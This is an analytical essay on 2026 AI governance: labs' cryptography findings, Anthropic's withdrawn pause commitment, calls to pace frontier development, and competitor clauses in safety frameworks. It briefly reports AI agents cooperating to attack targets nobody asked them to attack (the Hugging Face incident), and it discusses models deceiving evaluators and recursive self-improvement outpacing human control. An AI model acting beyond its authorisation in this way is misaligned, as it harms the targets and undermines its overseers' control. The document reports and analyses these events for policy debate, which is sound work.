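The evidence had changed more than the danger itself, since the mathematics was the same as before. A few people now knew that the danger had been greater than previously thought. Discovery can also add to the danger, because a spy can steal a finding once someone has made it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third group with similar models could probably do so too.

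Governments and labs mostly responded by bringing forward existing deadlines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch to post-quantum methods from 2035 to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems already had to use these methods from 1 January 2027. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to speed up the switch immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

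Hurrying made sense even without an immediate threat. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that spies collect encrypted messages they cannot yet read, hoping to read them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and upgrading its encryption takes three. A record sent just before the upgrade must stay secret until year 13, so the hospital has a problem if anyone breaks the old encryption before then. If the hospital upgrades within a year, the risk ends in year 11 and spies have two fewer years of records to collect, though nothing the hospital does now can protect the records they already have.

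This was a new action under an existing strategy. The plan was written with quantum computers in mind rather than AI, but it did not depend on knowing who would weaken the old encryption or how. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) makes the related point that cryptographers design their systems on the assumption that any algorithm may one day fail. The government had no such preparation when Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak.

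Even so, many people in the alarmed public confused two sets of findings that came out within a week of each other. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Its main result was a method for quantum computers that beats earlier ones only when the keys are far longer than those in real use. A group of independent cryptographers found that it did not threaten those standards in practice. The separate weaknesses that the companies announced on 5 December affected older methods that people still use every day.

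The secret weaknesses were a reason to leave the old methods sooner, while the lattice papers were a small reason for caution about the new ones. Otto quotes Anthropic saying that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the new methods over the long run. Organisations can respond to both findings by upgrading now and making sure they can replace the new algorithms too if necessary.

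*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi Mowshowitz) traces some of the early panic to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written on 25 November that the labs were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells". The rumours were partly right, because the labs did have undisclosed discoveries, but nobody had "cracked" encryption. When the NSA issued its warning, it and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. By the Saturday, an official was telling the public they did not need to hoard food.

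The evidence was secret, so an investor had little to go on. But most organisations did not need to know how bad the weaknesses were, because adopting the new algorithms quickly was sound advice either way. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) gave businesses that advice even though they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

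### The request to pause research

The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. HeadTopics describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only through small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. It reports that the NSA made the request before the public rumours began. If so, the agency was responding to what the companies had told it rather than to the alarm.

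*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

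It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes it as a sign that they were still running tests. The companies did restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

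The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued against a slowdown the day before. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports caution in publishing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop looking for weaknesses, others can still find them, and Goldwasser doubts that a few American labs can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest here, since they would prefer that the government not slow their research.

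Her argument works well against an adversary that is making the same discoveries independently. If a foreign lab is six months behind, a six-month pause erases the defenders' lead. The argument is weaker if the adversary steals discoveries. A foreign lab whose own research is five years behind could catch up in a day by copying a finding, so every new result that an American lab stores on its computers adds to the danger. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how far behind foreign labs are and how well American labs protect their secrets. The NSA probably knows more about both than Goldwasser does, but it has not published its reasons.

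Small, closely guarded teams would partly address both concerns, since the research would continue and thieves would have fewer people and computers to target. Goldwasser also welcomes closer coordination between the labs and security agencies, so she and the NSA may disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. The main drawback of such teams is that outside cryptographers could not check their work, and Goldwasser thinks this scrutiny is a large part of what makes encryption strong.

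VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach, also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The reviews may well be careful, but without published criteria, a developer whose model fails cannot tell whether officials found something dangerous or, as Anthropic suspected in June, misunderstood what they saw.

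## Why did labs drop pause commitments and then call for a slowdown?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. Anthropic seems to have changed its mind twice, though it may have followed a single strategy of refusing to stop alone but slowing down if others do.

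### How the promise changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to need the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. The company defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher largely undefined, since the models that would need them were several generations away.

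The promise had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 version said Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024 the company made the exception much wider, to allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

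| Version | Rule on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same, but with an exception if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise, only promises to delay in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that Anthropic may consider pausing in other situations too |

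Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding measures are now in the second group. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change affected only what it would do about more capable future models.

Anthropic described the April addition as mostly a clarification. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it has not promised to. Any company is free to consider pausing, so this gives outsiders little to rely on. But it shows that Anthropic had not adopted a rule against pausing on its own.

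### Two accounts of the decision

In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests had been much less conclusive than it expected, so it could not make a strong public case that its models were dangerous. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which had concluded that its own highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

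Together, these reasons show that Anthropic's plan had depended on governments and other companies acting as well. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it might not manage the later safeguards alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, its test results would have convinced the others to act. The results were ambiguous and governments were not convinced, so Anthropic was left with a promise it might have to keep alone.

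The company considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would violate the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to change the policy openly before any model reached those levels.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, attributed the change mainly to flaws in the original design. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had been pushing for this revision since February 2025. He did not think that current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, so in his view neither a new danger nor a recent political discovery had prompted the change.

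These accounts are compatible, because an old political problem can still be a reason to fix a policy. But they would justify the reversal in different ways. If Anthropic had changed its policy because politicians had recently lost interest in safety, it would have been responding to new circumstances. Karnofsky instead claimed to have found a mistake, so he needed to say what it was.

He named several mistakes. He had overestimated how much tests would reveal. He had set goals by asking what would make the risk low, without knowing whether anyone could achieve them, and had assumed that companies would object to the impossible ones. He had also expected the policies to be easy to revise. These mistakes are specific enough to meet the standard for changing one's mind without new evidence, because each would be a mistake whether or not anyone was alarmed.

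Karnofsky also denied that a voluntary pause had been a main goal of the policies. He had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test measures that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He thought they had partly achieved the first goal. Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which required cooperation from many busy teams, and he doubted it would have done so without a public target. That target worked because it was ambitious but achievable, whereas the goals for later levels were so far out of reach that staff did not know where to start.

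### The grey zone

Karnofsky's first main argument is that a lab can spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models would not help people make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

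A safety test can become less informative as models learn more. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could really help someone make a weapon. A dangerous model would pass a biology quiz 95% of the time. When only 5% of harmless models could pass, a pass would raise the lab's estimate to 83% and a failure would lower it to about 1%. But models have since learned much more ordinary biology, and 70% of harmless ones now pass, so a pass raises the estimate only to 25%. That estimate is too high for the lab to reassure the public and too low to persuade a sceptical government.

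A better experiment would help, such as testing whether novices do better in a real laboratory when they have a chatbot. However, Anthropic found that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. The lab then has results for an older model and has to guess about the current one.

In the grey zone, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A lab facing a 25% chance of danger pauses if it must first show that the risk is low, but continues if it has to pause only when someone shows that the risk is high. Anthropic's old policy was closer to the first rule, which was practical to follow in 2025 because the safeguards were ready. At the next level, the same uncertainty could have meant stopping for years.

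Pausing under uncertainty can still be right when the possible harm is irreversible, so Karnofsky's argument also depends on the claim that a pause by one lab would achieve little. He expected other developers to treat it as an opportunity, and he thought politicians would accuse a company of crying wolf if it raised the alarm without strong evidence. If a pause had a good chance of persuading others to stop, the uncertainty would be a reason to pause and gather better evidence.

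He did not rule out such a pause. He thought it could be right in some future political situation, but that nobody could yet describe that situation precisely enough to put it into a binding rule. This is the problem of unlisted contingencies again, since the lab can't specify the right moment to stop or the right safeguard.

### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky's second argument is that the people judging Anthropic's tests knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that they would then have to protect the model from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing or slowing down almost as much.

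Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing overall risk every three to six months. A worrying conclusion no longer stops work automatically, so staff should find it easier to be honest.

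This is a serious argument, partly because Karnofsky was describing his own workplace. But the pressure came from both the severity of the consequence and the fact that the company was judging itself. Anthropic removed the severe consequence, but it could instead have let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky answered that outside review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers were hard to find, since many experts had friends at Anthropic or might want donations from its staff. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of damage, because the company could not easily defend itself without revealing secrets.

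Some pressure also remains, because a company that announces that its own product is dangerous can expect trouble from customers, regulators and investors even if no rule makes it stop. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research. A model no longer crosses it if AI greatly speeds up research but something else keeps overall progress steady. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture runaway progress. That may well be the right definition, but an outsider can't tell whether staff would have been as quick to notice a flaw that made the threshold too hard to cross.

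A Risk Report may also have less effect than a pause. GovAI points out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. People are likely to react less strongly to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but explains why the company is going ahead anyway.

### What people thought they had been promised

Many critics accepted that the old policy had problems but objected that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when the critic asked whether it had broken an earlier promise not to push AI forward. By the critic's account, the employees disputed that there was any such promise and pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment people should hold them to.

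Another critic said that people had chosen careers partly because they trusted the commitment to pause. Everyone had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards, but few had expected it to remove the rule that tied them to a pause.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. But he noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that in 2023 he and METR had proposed an exception for reckless competitors. He had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition, and he had expected the same of this one. He was also surprised that people gave so few specific examples of who had promised them what. Another defender of the policy added that the original plan had depended on governments turning voluntary rules into law, and no longer made sense once this became very unlikely.

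The critics' best point is that if Anthropic can remove a rule whenever its leaders stop agreeing with it, then a pause really depended on whether the leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, rather than on a capability threshold. The wider exception of 2024 doesn't fully answer this, because it applied only if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic pressed the government to act. The company did not use that exception. Instead, it changed the policy while the situation it feared had, in its own words, "not yet arisen".

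It is hard to say whether the change passes the third question in the test for a justified change, which asks whether the company would have written the new rule if someone in 2023 had described the present situation. Karnofsky says he would have wanted a much less ambitious policy if he had known how people would treat it. The employees who described the policy as binding would presumably have said that it was meant for exactly this situation, with competition and unhelpful politicians. People at Anthropic seem to have held both views, and outsiders heard the second more often.

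Critics also complained that Anthropic had not tried hard enough to get help. If a company says competition is forcing it to give up a safety measure, one would expect it to ask for help loudly. Critics thought Anthropic was treating the lack of political will as something it couldn't change, though its own leaders had argued publicly against slowing down. GovAI similarly concluded that Anthropic was pushing for regulation less than its reasoning implied it should.

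### The three options

GovAI compares three things that Anthropic could have done:

1. Keep the promise, and actually pause if the safeguards were not ready.
2. Keep the promise, but use the exception to carry on.
3. Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

The first option would have meant falling behind and, in Anthropic's view, losing the ability to do safety research on the best models. The second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the risk from everyone else's, even when they added a lot. GovAI prefers the third, though it disliked the change at first. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so it thought less had been lost than other critics did.

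The comparison is persuasive if those are the only options. However, the third option has the same temptation as the second, because Anthropic may still justify a dangerous model by pointing to the risk from its competitors. The new policy makes this more awkward, since the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report whenever that argument is a major part of the justification.

Anthropic could also have kept a smaller commitment, such as pausing for a fixed number of weeks after a worrying result while outsiders examined the evidence. That would have been a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt, so staff would have had less reason to avoid triggering it. GovAI suggests other modest commitments, such as a minimum budget for safety work or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. Karnofsky wanted fewer rigid commitments after seeing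 how the old ones had worked, so the omission was probably deliberate.

### A slowdown, if necessary

Over the summer, several people in the industry said they might support slowing down under certain conditions. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI, which in four years had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at AI companies. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for laws requiring transparency. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency that could block dangerous models. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at cyberattacks had unsettled the security industry that spring.

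OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of rapid progress, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that the company might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare for new abilities.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but did not ask for a slowdown itself. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee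 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they made this request because each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet had the technical or political means to slow down together.

This was close to what Anthropic had argued in February. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would need to pace it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a signatory who wanted a slowdown, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew meant a temporary one, to a speed still much faster than that summer's.

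The letter and OpenAI's statement resemble if-then commitments with a vague "if". Neither specified how fast progress would have to be, or what sort of incident would be serious enough, to meet the condition. That was understandable in a letter that 1,200 people had to agree on. But it meant that when somebody announced a few weeks later that the time had come, outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the announcement reflected new evidence or only a change in mood.

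### Amodei's two essays

Amodei made that announcement on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the beginning of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which many AI agents cooperated to attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

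He treated the incident as a warning shot. It had done little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also pointed to similar but less severe incidents at other companies, though several of those shared a faulty test set-up, so the Hugging Face attack was the stronger evidence.

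Amodei also explained why he had opposed a pause in 2023. Models were then too simple to deceive anyone or pursue goals in the world, so a lab would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying their alignment to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models could misbehave in ways that researchers could learn a lot from, and he thought an extra year or two spent on this work could greatly reduce the danger.

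His plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to employees' so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* reports that Altman promised to do the same.

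Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper had some grounds for this view, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China during the slowdown.

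The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, was more specific. It proposed a law that would require risk assessment, outside testing and embedded evaluators, give the government powers over dangerous models, and set a speed limit on self-improvement. Under that limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

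Anthropic also took some steps alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

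### How much a waiting period slows things down

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the older model in the meantime. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the researchers do as much as they could have done in 60 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. In general:

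delay per model = waiting period × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

The first number is realistic for Anthropic, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The second is a guess. With these numbers, a 14-day wait delays each model by about five days. If AI were six generations from some dangerous level, the total delay would be about four weeks. With waits of 60 to 90 days, it would be four to six months.

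Under the formula, the rule causes no delay if a new model is no better at research than the old one. The larger the improvement, the closer the delay comes to the full waiting period. This makes the idea attractive, because the rule has the most effect when progress is most likely to become hard to control.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a much more detailed model and got similar results. These are his median estimates, with a lot of uncertainty around them:

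| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

He estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because its other research continued, though he thought the estimate was slightly too low.

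These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would not be enough, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates an international agreement. Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

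Anthropic called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might extend it. A short wait lets a company find out what the rule disrupts, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose. The difference is consistent with a company being willing to give up a little of its lead alone and much more if its rivals have to do the same.

### The charge of regulatory capture

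Some opponents thought that Amodei wanted regulation mainly to protect Anthropic from competition. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied to the September essay the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so if their unreleased models frightened them, they should "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission. He argued that slowing down would earn them goodwill for the next debate about regulation, while refusing would show that they wanted regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour the companies it regulates.

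This challenge was stronger than it may sound because it targeted the reasoning behind Anthropic's February decision. The company had argued that if it stopped, less careful developers would set the pace. That danger was much smaller if only OpenAI was close enough to overtake it and OpenAI's chief executive also wanted to slow down. Each company could slow a little, watch the other, and keep slowing if the other did the same.

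But each company would need to know what the other was doing, and secret training runs are hard to detect from outside. The embedded evaluators are partly meant to solve this problem. An explicit agreement between two dominant companies to hold back their products could also break competition law, which is why Amodei asked for government support. Sacks saw that request as an attempt to form a cartel. Amodei himself acknowledged that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, which limits how long two American companies could safely hold back.

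The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that strict rules would crush new companies that could not afford to comply. It also questions the independence of METR, one of the evaluators that Amodei favours. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. These connections are a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to choose its evaluators. They also give Karnofsky a personal interest in Anthropic's success, which may bias his argument that the company should be free to keep training.

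The claim about new companies is weaker. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a start-up would be exempt for a long time. The burden would fall on Anthropic and its large competitors, and any advantage would come from slowing rivals trying to catch up.

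Sacks made the same accusation before anyone at Anthropic had called for a slowdown. In October 2025, he accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. Their motives don't determine whether the proposals are good, because a rule can help the company that suggests it and still make people safer.

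Anthropic's delays in November are some evidence against the charge. They were small, but Sacks had asked the companies to slow down without waiting for a law, and Anthropic had started to. The timing is harder to interpret because both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September. A dramatic warning about their own power might have attracted investors, but a promise to slow down could have put them off, since new abilities were a large part of what they were paying for.

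### One strategy or two?

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise to pause alone | Withdrawn | Not restored |
| Action by the whole industry | Recommended safety standards | Proposed a law, including a waiting period |
| Slower progress as a goal | No | Yes |
| Slowing down alone | Possible, but not planned | A six-week delay and a 14-day wait |

In February, Anthropic abandoned its 2023 rule and reversed its position on making a binding promise to pause unilaterally. Its strategy on that question had not changed again by November. In the second essay, Amodei wrote that the company's basic approach "remains the same" and that a pause was still "both infeasible and undesirable".

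Amodei called for a joint slowdown, which does not necessarily mean he would support a joint pause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that he has never made clear whether he would want a full pause if every country took part. His worry about authoritarian states is an objection only to a pause that they ignore, but his belief that AI can be built safely and bring great benefits would apply to any pause. Karnofsky had been more open to a joint pause in February, when he wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a dangerous system if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

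Amodei did change his mind about whether the industry should try to slow down. Early in 2026 he had argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not see the race as a coordination problem, since some companies would welcome a rival's pause. By September Amodei was calling for coordination, first between companies and then between governments, though Anthropic's rule about its own conduct stayed much the same.

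Between dropping their pause commitments and calling for a slowdown, labs saw new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, which METR later supported with a measurement. The Hugging Face incident also showed what a large group of agents might do without instructions. Both developments bear directly on the danger, and the opposite news would have weakened the case for a slowdown. For example, if AI had stopped speeding up research, a waiting period would have had little purpose.

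A slowdown had also become more likely to work. In February Anthropic could reasonably doubt that any competitor would join it. By mid-September more than 1,200 employees and the heads of its main American rivals had said they were willing in principle. Much of that willingness came from alarm. The alarm had grown again when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned days before the first essay and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alarm among rivals can justify proposing a joint slowdown because it affects whether those rivals will cooperate, even though it is not evidence that models are dangerous.

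China's position, Amodei's main reason for calling a slowdown untenable, had changed much less. In September he addressed this concern by arguing for tighter chip controls and a slowdown short enough to preserve the American lead. He could have made the same argument in January, so here he seems to have weighed China's position differently because the danger now looked greater.

The evidence therefore explains most of the change, but nobody can check this against a rule, because Anthropic had not written down in February what would lead it to call for a slowdown. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone training beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so its own delay also depends on the company's judgment rather than a written rule.

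## Should a lab lower its safeguards because a rival has?

A lab that will slow down if its rivals do may also want to lower its safeguards if they are careless. Several developers have a competitor clause in their safety frameworks, which lets them change their safeguards according to what rivals do. A lab that lowers its safeguards under such a clause has not reversed its strategy, because the rule already allowed for this. But a lab can follow a bad rule consistently, so the clause still needs its own justification.

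### Risk compared with what?

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, while marginal risk is the amount a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), lists several possible baselines, including a person working without AI, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

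The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a lab's model appears to add. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack this year is 0.2% if nobody has a capable model, 1% if either a lab or its rival releases one, and 1.1% if both do. The lab's model adds 0.8 percentage points compared with a world without such models, which is eight times the 0.1 points that the same model adds if the rival has already released its own.

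Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because testers can give two models the same tasks and compare the results, while catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. Other industries also use marginal risk. European transport rules, for example, require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But those rules use good practice as the baseline, whereas a competitor clause lets a lab compare itself with a careless rival. As Williams and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

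Still, there is a good argument for looking at rivals. Suppose 100 people try to use a lab's model for cyberattacks each year, and the lab's safeguards stop 90 of them. Then a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of the 90 switch to it. The lab's safeguards now prevent only 10 attacks a year, but they cost as much to run as before. They take up staff time and can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and evaluation adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Safeguards also frustrate honest users, some of whom may leave for the unprotected model. The lab might prevent more attacks by spending the same money on helping companies repair their software.

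### What the clauses allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Three of the six developers have since changed their wording.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that it had already drawn criticism. The clause still applies, since OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and by late September it was still working on new rules for training. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only on four conditions:

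1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

A consistent strategy needs to separate evidence from alarm, and the first condition does this. A rumour that a rival is cutting corners would not meet it. However, rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about the safeguards on those other models. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected the decision.

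Google's wording has changed several times:

| Version | How rivals affect Google's safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No mention of rivals' models as a baseline |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Google removed that sentence, but may adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
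| 3.1, April 2026 | Google considers other public models when it judges safeguards against misuse, and may accept security that matches theirs |

Under version 2.0, Google's whole framework could depend on what other developers did. The current version is narrower, but it makes comparison with other developers part of ordinary decisions. Google reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It does not list this consideration among the factors that matter for deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research. On security, Google can accept protection that only matches what others apply to similar models, while OpenAI promises to keep its protection above its rival's.

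Meta originally built the comparison with rivals into its risk threshold. It asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model reached the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. Neither model is essential, because a terrorist could use the other, so both companies could conclude that their models are below the threshold. Meta's current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a different test, whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which could be true of both. Meta still evaluates a group of comparable models, including other companies', to help it anticipate risks and choose safeguards.

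Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools. Microsoft explicitly includes models with public weights among these tools, but neither company explains how much a rival's model would affect its decisions.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. Since it dropped its pause commitment, partly because it feared falling behind such rivals, its policy has instead described situations in which rivals' behaviour would oblige it to do more. Anthropic lists three in Appendix A:

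| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
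| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely.

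The first scenario binds Anthropic when delay is easiest, because a company with a clear lead can stop for a while without losing it. In the second, Anthropic would not be the only careful company. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that case, but it has not promised to.

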